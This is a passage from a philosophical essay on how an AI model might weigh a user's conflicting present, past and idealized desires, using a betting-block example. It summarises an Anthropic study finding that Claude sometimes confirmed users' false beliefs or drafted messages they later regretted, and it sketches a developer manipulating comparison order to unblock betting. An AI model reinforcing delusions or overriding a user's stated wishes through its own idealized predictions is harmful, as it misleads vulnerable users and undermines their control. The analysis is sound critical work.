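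Pettigrew thinks the reasoning goes wrong even in everyday cases, because it ignores what the person values now and compares the wrong outcomes. He imagines a diner choosing between two menus, each starting with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first menu is pill A followed by lemon sorbet, and the second is pill B followed by chocolate ice cream. After pill A, the diner would rate the sorbet at 8 and the ice cream at 10. After pill B, he would rate the sorbet at −10 and the ice cream at −8. He would therefore wish he were eating the ice cream if he chose the first menu, and be glad he wasn't eating the sorbet if he chose the second. But he should choose the first, because he would enjoy its dessert and dislike the other. His choice should depend on how much he would value what he gets from each menu, not on whether he would prefer it to what he missed.

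### Weighing the selves against one another

Pettigrew proposes that a person should consult all her selves. He compares her to an organisation whose chief executive changes over time, with each self deciding in turn on behalf of the past, present and future ones. The self in charge uses her current beliefs about the facts, but she values each outcome by a weighted average of the values that her different selves would give it:

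U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The weights add up to 1. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She has always valued the conservation job at 6 and a police career at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to value that life at 18. If her future self has weight w, the police career is worth 2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w. This is more than 6 when w is greater than ¼, so in that case she should join the police.

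The theory doesn't specify the weights, but Pettigrew suggests that people have reason to give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices still benefit them. Without some preference for selves with similar values, a person could too easily abandon her principles for ones that are easier to satisfy. In an unjust society, she might do better by learning to like the injustice than by fighting it. Giving less weight to selves with distant values also explains why the young nobleman would bind himself. The more strongly his older self would want to keep the land, the further that self's values would be from the young man's, and the less weight they would get.

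The noon and midnight conflict shows why this is hard to apply to an assistant. Suppose the woman values tonight's bet at −2.5 at noon, at +2.5 at midnight, and at −5 the next morning, when she looks back and counts the pleasure and the cost in full. With equal weights, the average is about −1.7. If the noon and morning selves share the remaining weight equally, the midnight self needs more than 60% of the total for the average to favor the bet. But if whichever self is deciding gives herself a weight of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each, the average is −2.125 at noon and +0.625 at midnight. The formula then favors the block at noon and the bet at midnight, so the conflict remains. Pettigrew designed his theory for a person making her own decision, who has a present standpoint from which to set the weights. An assistant that serves her at both times would have to choose one of her standpoints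 or treat them all alike.

Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) makes a different objection to the weights. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves whose values are similar to the present self's, which supports signing. Burri reverses the case. Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer to give the money to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although her later values seem morally better.

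Burri grants that Pettigrew's theory could give extra weight to better values. But she objects that the theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it can fit almost any decision and gives people little practical guidance. She doubts that any other decision theory can do much better. An assistant that gave extra weight to better values would have to judge whether charity is better than portraits, so it would rely on its own view of what is good as well as on what Fernanda endorses.

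## Endorsement under ideal conditions, and how the choice of conditions becomes arbitrary

When a woman wants a betting site blocked at noon and unblocked at midnight, an assistant might consider what she would want if she were rested, well informed and in no hurry. It would then unblock the site only if she would approve of the bet under those conditions. This is hypothetical endorsement, which philosophers have worked out in most detail as a theory of what is good for a person. Its defenders have to specify the conditions, and different specifications can lead to opposite verdicts.

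### Why defenders give up on actual attitudes

A person may want things that won't benefit her and have no desire for things that would. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. In another of its examples, someone would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. In a third case, from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol.

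Tiredness and pressure can have the same effect even when a person has no false beliefs. The drunk man who wants to send his resignation at midnight may know everything relevant about his job and his manager.

The cases call for different remedies. The man with the petrol needs only one fact. The pineapple case requires tasting the fruit or imagining its taste very well, and the drunk man needs a night's sleep. Theories of hypothetical endorsement differ mainly in which of these remedies they supply and how much of each.

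### Four procedures

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a person exposes her desires to facts and logic. She brings the relevant available information to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the moments when it bears on what she wants. Nobody may sway her with praise, rewards, prestige or evaluative language. Brandt calls this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counts a desire as rational if it would survive the process or arise from it. The woman with the betting app would go over her wins and losses each time she felt the urge to bet. If the urge faded, Brandt would call it irrational. But her disapproval of betting would have to go through the same process, and both the urge and the disapproval might survive.

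In two papers from 1986, Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what an adviser, a fully informed and fully rational version of her, would want her to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the ordinary person, not for himself, because their needs differ. A fully informed version of the woman might have no urge to bet and no need for a block, but still want the woman to keep hers.

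David Lewis's account in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) is the closest to the endorsement criterion, because it defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. For Lewis, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it when they had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, which doesn't require knowing every truth about the world. The woman would have to imagine accurately what a year of evenings would be like with betting and without it, and then see which desire she wanted to have.

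Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want under ideal conditions. In his example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps him by handing him box B. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would compute what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. He meant this as a goal for an extremely powerful AI, but an AI could also run the procedure for one user. He recognized that the computed wishes might be unpredictable or contradict one another, and that they might be so distant from a person's present thinking that nobody could explain them to her.

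The phrase "the people they wished they were" reintroduces second-order volitions. A man whose church taught him to be ashamed of wanting other men may wish he did not have that desire. If a procedure idealizes him according to that wish, his ideal self will disapprove of the desire. The procedure would then presuppose that higher-order desires have authority, which critics of Frankfurt had asked him to justify.

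### Enoch's challenge

The philosopher David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies these theories' use of ideal conditions. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. On an idealizing theory, something is good for a person because she would want it under conditions C.
2. Anyone who holds this needs a reason to consult her attitudes under C instead of the attitudes she actually has.
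3. People normally improve the conditions for a judgement so that it will be a better guide to some fact that doesn't depend on the judgement.
4. On an idealizing theory there is no such fact, because her attitudes under C are what make the thing good for her.
5. So the normal reason isn't available, and without another one the choice of C is ad hoc.

Enoch illustrates the third step with a watch. It makes sense to replace the battery before relying on a watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, if an assistant believed that whether betting is good for the woman doesn't depend on her attitudes, it would have an excellent reason to wait until she was sober. But if her attitudes determine what is good for her, her drunk attitudes seem to determine it just as much as her sober ones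 do.

Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that idealized theories give more plausible results. He replies that many theories could give the right results, and that a theory also needs its own rationale. Another reason is that people already try to imagine their options fully before they trust their desires. Enoch agrees that they do, but thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find.

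### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers that the ideal conditions do help the person detect an independent fact, but the fact is what the option would be like, not whether it is valuable. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, for example, careful testers would vary the order of the flavours, have her cleanse her palate between them, and make sure she is equally hungry for each. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour. The testers don't need a view about which one she ought to prefer, and can even run the test double-blind.

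Sobel supports this with a point about desire, using the example of a woman who wants to be married to her sweetheart but would stop wanting it if she knew what the marriage would be like. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so her desire isn't, in Sobel's sense, genuinely for the marriage as it is. A theory that bases a person's good on her desires therefore has its own reason to prefer informed ones. Sobel also doubts that anyone chose full information to rig the results, since critics regularly complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want.

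Sobel rejects Enoch's suggestion that actual desires are the natural starting point for these theories. Enoch holds that only actual desires keep a person's good from being alien to her. But visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice because the resulting desires would not be her own. People are also alienated from some of their actual desires, as the woman is from her urge to bet. Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the observation that these theorists count only some of a person's responses.

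Sobel seems right about information. His argument gives an assistant a good reason to show the woman her annual losses before relying on her approval, even if the assistant has no opinion about gambling. But his argument justifies only conditions that make her picture of the options more accurate. After a hundred evenings of betting, she may know exactly what tonight's bet would be like and still be torn about placing it. An accurate forecast doesn't settle whether she should reflect quickly or slowly, alone or with friends, or what she should do about the conflict that remains.

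### The analogy with colour

Another reply compares value with colour. Suppose that to be red is just to be disposed to look red to people. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp but is still white, so this theory must specify which looks count, such as how things look to ordinary viewers in daylight. It can do so without supposing that shirts also have a colour independent of anyone's vision. In the conference talk *Normative reasons*, Jurjako argues that defenders of a theory of reasons can answer Enoch in this way as long as the theory can distinguish appearance from reality. A bet can seem worth making at midnight without being worth making, and that distinction is enough for the theory to discount how the bet seems.

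The comparison shows that some idealizing is legitimate, but it gives little help in choosing the conditions. Daylight varies too, so a shirt looks slightly bluer in the shade than in full sun, but nobody minds because the difference is small and people agree about nearly everything else. The choice between kinds of reflection can matter much more, since an evening of betting can look like a harmless pleasure after one kind and a waste of life after another.

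Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to the analogy between value and colour. Seeing a colour is a response to something in the object that produces the experience, whereas a responsible person appreciates a value in light of many moral considerations. If so, the equivalent of "an ordinary viewer" would have to include a way of weighing those considerations, and people disagree about how to do that more than they disagree about what counts as normal lighting.

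In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational. He uses "rational" in a thin sense, close to choosing effective means to one's ends, and doesn't assume that rational people with different psychologies will agree. He also leaves the notion somewhat open, so that people can refine it through their experience and their relations with others. That is sensible for a philosopher, but an engineer building an assistant on this theory would have to specify what he leaves open.

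Enoch made one exception to his challenge, for theorists who admit that ordinary talk about value assumes an independent truth and propose to replace it with talk about idealized attitudes. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, asks what would justify the replacement. People may need the concept of a moral reason to describe what matters regardless of what anyone cares about, and a revised concept that can't do this may no longer be worth having. The objection has less force for assistants, because their designers need a workable standard for deciding what to help with, and most of those decisions concern a user's own good, not morality. But designers who defend their standard as a useful replacement can't also claim that it reveals what was good for the user all along.

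### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel's reply to Enoch relies on an accurate forecast of every option, but he had earlier doubted that such a forecast was possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he considered what a person would need to compare all her possible first kisses. She could experience only one of them as someone who had never kissed anybody, so she couldn't learn what the others would have been like as a first kiss. Making her forget each kiss before the next would solve that, but she would have to remember them all together at the end to compare them, and nobody knows how that would affect her.

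The woman who bets has a similar problem. An informed comparison of her possible lives would include one in which she never placed a bet, but she can no longer know what a Saturday afternoon is like for someone to whom the odds mean nothing.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the difficulty goes beyond memory. Many lives can be appreciated only by someone with a particular character. A life of prayer looks different to people with and without faith, and no single personality could fully hold every such outlook. The theorist must therefore decide what character the informed person has when she compares lives. Full information doesn't settle this, because she takes it in through whatever character she has. It is also unclear why the ordinary person should defer to someone so different from her.

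David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt. The same facts can be represented vividly in words, pictures or numbers, and each may affect what a person wants. The woman could see her losses accurately as an annual total, a list of evenings, or a photograph of the holiday the money would have bought.

In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being, but he granted that an idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. This is a problem for full-information theories because less information is easier to justify and to supply. They need total information, which may be incoherent, only to claim that the resulting verdict is final.

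The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that someone with full information would hardly be recognisable. He imagines an enhanced self with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of elaborate patterns of light computing something the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept for. The enhanced self isn't sure how to explain that world's appeal, but says it is a little like happiness. The ordinary Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies. His enhanced self insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but the ordinary Carlsmith has no way to tell whether it has discovered something precious or just developed alien values.

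### Order, speed, company and stopping

The problems remain even if a person can take in all the relevant information. A simple model shows how the order of experiences can matter. Let a number between −1 (firmly against) and +1 (firmly in favour) stand for the woman's attitude to betting, and suppose each vivid experience moves her halfway from her current attitude to the one it encourages. She starts at 0. A happy Saturday of small bets with her sister pulls her towards +1, and a morning with her bank statements pulls her towards −1.

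Saturday first: 0 → +0.5 → −0.25

Bank statements first: 0 → −0.5 → +0.25

She has had the same two experiences in both cases, but ends up mildly against betting in one and mildly in favour in the other. More reflection doesn't resolve this, because if she keeps returning to the two experiences in turn, her attitude ends up alternating between about +⅓ and −⅓, and the verdict depends on when she stops. A theorist can't take her view "in the limit" either, because her attitude never converges.

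The halfway figure is invented, and the order would not matter under every rule. If every experience counted equally, however late it came, her final attitude would be a plain average. Which rule better describes how people reflect is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith suspects that people's values often depend on the order of their experiences. For example, someone might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca, make new friends there and come to hold views he would never have reached if he had met someone else first.

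Thinking faster is one of the four changes in Yudkowsky's formula. If the woman thought through a year's worth of arguments in the hour after a heavy loss, the loss would still hurt when she finished. If she took a year over the same arguments, the pain would have faded, and she would also have been bored, hungry and in love. Neither pace is obviously correct, because slow reflection lets passing moods cancel out but also gives her time to get used to things she ought not to accept.

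The company she keeps while reflecting could matter as much. She might reflect among people who have given up gambling, with an uncle who places a small bet every Saturday, or by herself. The uncle and the people who quit can all be honest with her. The phrase "had grown up further together" makes company one of the conditions but doesn't specify whose.

A theorist must also decide which experiences belong in the process. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to him too. If his ideal self has read it, his ideal self is an egoist who is glad to have read it. A rule excluding influences that would work whatever their content, such as a speaker who could have persuaded him of anything, might not exclude the novel, because it may work only because of its content. The rule would also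 exclude the influence of growing up in a particular town, since people would have come to love whichever town they grew up in, and nobody thinks that attachment is brainwashing.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

Nothing in the world determines the right procedure for reflection, so Carlsmith considers whether the person could choose it herself, perhaps by using the conditions she now favours. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about betting. This approach would also exempt her opinion about procedures from criticism, though she might well want to revise it if she learned that it would lead her to give up something she loves. And some people would choose badly, for example by favouring a method that fixed their current beliefs in place before they had learned anything.

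The other possibility is to use the conditions she would favour if she were idealized. This is circular, like asking a group to choose the best voting method by using whichever voting method is best. Requiring only that people endorse a procedure after going through it is too easy a test, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would endorse the brainwashing.

There is also no natural place to stop idealizing. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, and another ten checked each step, a hundred copies or a second layer of checking would seem better still. Frankfurt's critics saw a similar problem in his account, which gave no reason to stop at second-order desires. He answered that a person could end the series by committing herself to one of her desires. With idealizations, only the actual person could make such a commitment, and her judgement is what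 the idealizations were meant to improve.

Avoiding the circularity still leaves indeterminacy, because many idealization procedures could reasonably be considered the right one, and they may lead to different verdicts. Carlsmith doesn't think this makes idealization useless, because the procedures may still agree about a great deal. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks.

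Carlsmith's less familiar objection is that the theory makes people passive. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has that information. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would do in her current situation, but that is what she is trying to decide. If every version of her, including the ideal one, tries to match another version's decision, none of them ever makes one. At some point she has to choose without a standard to copy. Carlsmith concludes that a person isn't bound by what she would value under conditions that once seemed ideal to her. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be a villain, and Carlsmith's answer was that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

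This seems right about ideal selves, and it reduces them to advisers whom a person may consult and ignore. It doesn't help an assistant decide between the woman's choice at noon and her choice at midnight, since she makes both. But it does count against an assistant that treats its calculation of her ideal self as final.

### Ideal selves who disagree

Horne (*Synthese*, 2022) argues that theories based on a person's own desires leave her with more possible answers than theories based on objective values. Ideal conditions remove some options, such as drinking the petrol, but add others that she would like if she knew of them, such as a fruit she has never tasted or a local troupe of Morris dancers.

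Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and stimulating work, and wants very strongly to protect the environment. Fully informed versions of her might include a conservationist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in clean technology, and an eco-terrorist with close friends and a sense of purpose. The conservationist is horrified by the terrorist, who despises the conservationist's comfortable life. All of them started from Greenie's values and have made no mistake of fact or logic.

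Horne objects to favoring the ideal self most like Greenie as she is now, because likeness has no single measure. One could count the values that a self keeps, or consider how strong they are or how long Greenie has held them. And if her present values deserved special protection, it would be hard to see why she needed idealizing.

Another suggestion is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose the assistant computes three ideal versions of the woman who bets, and they compare three lives. In life A she never bets, in life B she bets within a small monthly budget, and in life C she bets whenever she likes.

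| Ideal self | First | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A | B | C | Less betting is always better |
| Sociable | B | C | A | She would miss Saturdays with her uncle, and a budget keeps them cheap |
| Impatient | C | A | B | She hates counting money, so she would sooner stop than keep to a budget |

The cautious and impatient selves prefer A to B, the cautious and sociable selves prefer B to C, and the sociable and impatient selves prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so whichever life the assistant chooses, two of the three selves would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority preference in 1785.

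If the assistant compares two lives first and then compares the winner with the third, the order decides the result. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C and A, the final winner is B.

The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, doesn't break the tie, because each life gets three points. No other rule that uses only the rankings, and treats all the selves and all the lives alike, can pick a single winner. Replacing every A in the table with B, every B with C and every C with A gives the same three rankings, held by different selves. A rule that chose A from the original table would have to choose B from the new one, because it treats the lives alike. But it would also have to choose A, because it treats the selves alike and the two tables contain the same rankings.

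Horne expects that some voting method will usually produce an answer, for example by letting the selves report how strongly they feel. Suppose each self scores its favourite life 10 and its least favourite 0, and the cautious self gives its middle choice 6, the sociable one 8 and the impatient one 3. The totals are then 13 for A, 16 for B and 18 for C, so C wins. But if the cautious self cares twice as much about the decision, and its scores count double, the totals are 23, 22 and 18, and A wins. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different selves' feelings, and also how many selves to count. If the procedure happens to generate two cautious selves instead of one, A wins the Borda count by 5 points to 4 and 3. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power had a similar weakness, because it depended on how finely somebody had divided up the possible goals.

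Horne's own objection to voting is that it separates a person from her reasons. Hardly anyone could work out the result, and someone told the result might not feel inclined to follow it, especially if the selves in the majority had voted the same way for incompatible reasons.

### Agreement, choice and convention

An assistant could act only on the preferences that all the ideal selves share, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of acting where people's wishes agree. In the example, the three selves don't agree about any pair of lives, so the assistant learns nothing about betting. If there were a fourth life, in which the woman lost her home, all three would presumably rank it last, and the assistant could help her avoid it with some confidence. But it hardly needed ideal selves to learn that. Adding more selves can only reduce what they all agree on, and a single eccentric self can block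 any conclusion.

Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity helps less as the number of lives being compared grows, because the majority needed to rule out cycles grows too. With three lives, each self can support at most two of the three links in a cycle, so a rule that requires more than two thirds of the votes will never produce one. With ten lives, the rule must require more than nine tenths. As the requirement approaches unanimity, the rule makes fewer recommendations.

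Horne prefers to let the actual self choose among the ideal ones. A person should do what her ideal self would want, and her ideal self is the one she would pick if she could survey them all. Horne compares the chosen self to a trustee, who governs in her interest without taking instructions from her. Since every candidate is informed and coherent, she can't choose wrongly. She doesn't have to pick the one most like her; Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and recognise what she had been missing. Horne thinks people already do something like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a job because they wouldn't like who they would become in it.

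The proposal's main attraction is that it leaves the decision to the person whose life it is. But the woman may pick the cautious self at noon and the impatient one at midnight, and Horne's theory gives a determinate answer only if her choice among the selves is determinate. She also can't survey the selves directly. Either somebody has to describe them to her, in some order and at some length, or the assistant has to predict what she would choose if she saw them all. The predicted choice is another hypothetical one, made under conditions that somebody has specified.

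A convention can fix the conditions without any claim that one set is correct. European Union law generally gives online buyers fourteen days to change their minds. The exact number is arbitrary, but a period of about that length gives buyers time to examine what they bought, and everyone can know the rule in advance. A developer could similarly define a considered request to lift a betting block as one that a person makes sober, after a night's sleep, with last year's losses in front of her. The woman could read this definition, dispute it or ask for another.

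We have to judge a convention by its results, and following it can't show that the verdict is what she really values. Requiring a night's sleep also favours people who judge well when calm over those who, like the man who declines every invitation on Sunday afternoon, judge better when a friend is on the phone. The developer can reduce the harm by testing several reasonable conventions. The choice among them is harmless when they agree, but if waiting a night and waiting a week would give different answers, the assistant's prediction depends on a detail somebody picked, and it should leave the decision to her.

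### When the developer sets the conditions

When a company makes these choices on a user's behalf, it can determine the result. Suppose a developer earns a commission on bets. Its assistant compares life A with life B and finds that most of the woman's ideal selves prefer A. It then compares A with C, finds that most of them prefer C, and unblocks the betting sites. Each comparison was accurate, but the developer could have reached either of the other two lives by changing only the order. An engineer with no bad motive who listed the lives alphabetically would produce the same result for every user with a similar set of ideal selves.

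The woman can't check the verdict as she could check a sum. If she objects, the assistant can attribute her objection to tiredness or missing information, since it is relying on what she would think if she were rested and better informed. Further idealization makes this worse. Yudkowsky worried about wishes too distant for anyone to explain to the person who supposedly has them, and she is also least able to tell when these wishes are mistaken or fraudulent. Ideal reflection could serve as a baseline for detecting manipulation, but it is of little use if the suspected manipulator chooses that baseline.

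OpenAI has a rule that a model may not treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision she has made. This rule is a better safeguard than any particular list of ideal conditions, because it limits what the developer can do with the list.

A developer could go further and rely only on conditions that the assistant can bring about. The assistant can show the woman her losses, wait until morning and ask her. It can also record its prediction of her answer the night before, so that after fifty such mornings both of them know how often it was right. Nobody can check a prediction of what she would say after thinking for a thousand years, and a good record at predicting her answer the next morning is weak evidence that such a prediction is right.

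A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested building up to longer reflection in small steps, where the previous self approves each step. This is more credible than jumping straight to an idealized self, because at every stage the current self understands the next change well enough to refuse it. But the person who took the first step might still not approve of the last, and someone has to choose the order of the steps.

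Restricting the assistant to conditions it can create also has a drawback. The man whose church taught him to be ashamed will probably still be ashamed after he has slept well and learned the facts. He might need ten years and a move to a different city to think otherwise. If the assistant waits for an endorsement he can actually give, it will keep helping him avoid what he wants. It could instead act on the endorsement he would give after those ten years, but it would then be choosing for him which city, and so which influences, would shape his views.

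## What users of AI systems approve, say they want and later regret

An assistant that relies on its users' actual approval can look at how they rate its replies, which assistant they go back to, what they say they want, and what they say they regret doing. Researchers have studied all four, and the results often conflict.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study, which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, while their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked elsewhere.

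### Situational disempowerment

The study measures what its authors call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- her value judgements are inauthentic to her values, or
- her actions are misaligned with her values.

A conversation with an assistant disempowers a user to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, not passing preferences.

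They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her beliefs about the facts unchanged but pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above protecting the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, short of time, let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her position.

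Under this definition, empowerment doesn't depend on how many options a person has. A prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS loses a skill but isn't disempowered. Deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, which fits Dworkin's view that a nun who vows obedience can still be autonomous.

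Sharma and colleagues' definition is closer to the endorsement criterion, but it also requires a person's beliefs to be true. Suppose a man wholeheartedly approves of confronting his neighbours because he wrongly thinks they are spying on him. He is disempowered under this definition because his belief is false, although nothing is wrong on Frankfurt's account, since his desires agree at every level.

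A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the potential for harm in a doctor's control over prescriptions and medical knowledge, which exists even if she never misuses it. In a conversation with Claude, the potential is high when Claude confirms a delusion or when the user lets Claude make moral judgements or decisions that depend on personal values. The researchers call disempowerment "actualized" when the conversation contains signs that it happened.

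### How the researchers classified the conversations

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 of 1,499,397.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make harm more likely, namely treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it and personal vulnerability. When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that it had occurred. Finally, models grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers to read.

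To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

In the study, Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076%, as having severe potential for reality distortion. That is roughly 1% of the conversations that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, errors could account for the whole figure, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Many of the wrongly rated conversations would probably be moderate cases, so they might still be worrying.

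In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step also wrongly removed about 12% of those that the full classification rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad view of patterns and warn against treating the rates as precise.

### What they found

Reality distortion was the most common kind of severe disempowerment potential, at about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates still affect many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

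About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. That low rate fits the observation that unwanted desires seldom cause trouble in programming.

The researchers found signs of actualized reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and of actualized action distortion in about 270 (0.018%). They found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

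In cases of reality distortion, people came to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that someone they loved had hidden feelings for them. Some ended relationships or sent accusing messages as a result. Most kept these beliefs and expressed no regret. In cases of action distortion, people typically sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted, and soon wished they hadn't. The summaries include the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

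In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, users had usually asked for what they got, commonly confirmation of their suspicions, verdicts on their partners or the exact words to send, and they seldom objected to the answers. An assistant that checked only whether its user approved at the time would have found little wrong with most of these conversations.

### What regret detects and what it misses

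Regret is a useful warning when the mistake hasn't changed the person's judgement. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote for her can later regret that it doesn't sound like her, because she still has her own standards. But if a conversation with an AI convinces her that her colleagues are plotting against her, she will judge the conversation by that belief and may be grateful for it. She is then like the man hypnotised into being content with his craving, because the influence has changed how she judges it.

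The study's figures support this contrast less than they seem to, because the labelling rules partly created it. Opus could record action distortion only if a user had acted because of Claude and had also expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgement or values. People who sent Claude's messages and were pleased, or never mentioned the outcome, aren't counted in the 0.018%. A clear statement of a new false belief was enough for reality distortion. So the study can't show whether people regret unwise messages more often than false beliefs.

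The study shows that most people with a recorded false belief still held it when the conversation ended. Some may have changed their minds later, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time.

The same rules largely explain why the study found no cases of distorted value judgements. A case counted only if a user adopted a value under Claude's influence and then disowned it for that reason within one transcript. The instructions to Opus also listed a feeling of clarity or relief, and phrases such as "I've decided", as signs that a change of values was legitimate. But a person whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed might well feel relieved and say "I've decided". The study would therefore find no cases whether assistants never distorted people's values or did so without anyone noticing. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading this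 result as evidence that such distortion doesn't happen.

It would be hard to write better rules. An observer can check a belief about surveillance against the facts and call it false even if the believer never recants. There is no comparable way to check whether a woman's new view of loyalty is authentically hers. The researchers had to rely on her own rejection of it, but someone whose values had been successfully changed would not reject the new view.

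The labelling rules count regret about using the assistant at all, and they handle this kind of case particularly well. Someone who keeps coming back although she thinks she shouldn't is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She expresses a second-order volition against her use of Claude in her own words, so the assistant doesn't have to imagine what she would think under ideal conditions.

### Ratings and the models trained on them

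People can also rate Claude's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 conversations with such ratings, from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were positive. The positive share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings varied with whether users knew about the harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where Opus labelled actions or value judgements as distorted, which is expected because that label depends on regret.

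These comparisons don't prove that people like being disempowered. Users rate a conversation without seeing the replies they might have got instead, and those who bother to rate may differ from those who don't. Timing is also a problem, because the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period. Combining all the months would therefore make those conversations look somewhat better liked even if users rated them no differently from others in the same month. The paper reports the same pattern in ratings within every subject area, but it doesn't include a month-by-month comparison.

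A thumbs-up is also weak evidence of endorsement in Frankfurt's sense. If the woman with the betting app got her assistant to lift the block at midnight, she might well give it a thumbs-up for doing what she asked, whether or not she approved of the desire behind her request.

Ratings matter beyond the conversation because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. They often build a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a reply, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would reward disempowering ones.

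The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. To imitate stronger and stronger training, the researchers had the preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering replies among those picked stayed about the same as the samples grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

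This result is milder than the thumbs-up data might have suggested. At least on these invented conversations, training on such a model would neither push an assistant towards disempowering people nor correct one that already did.

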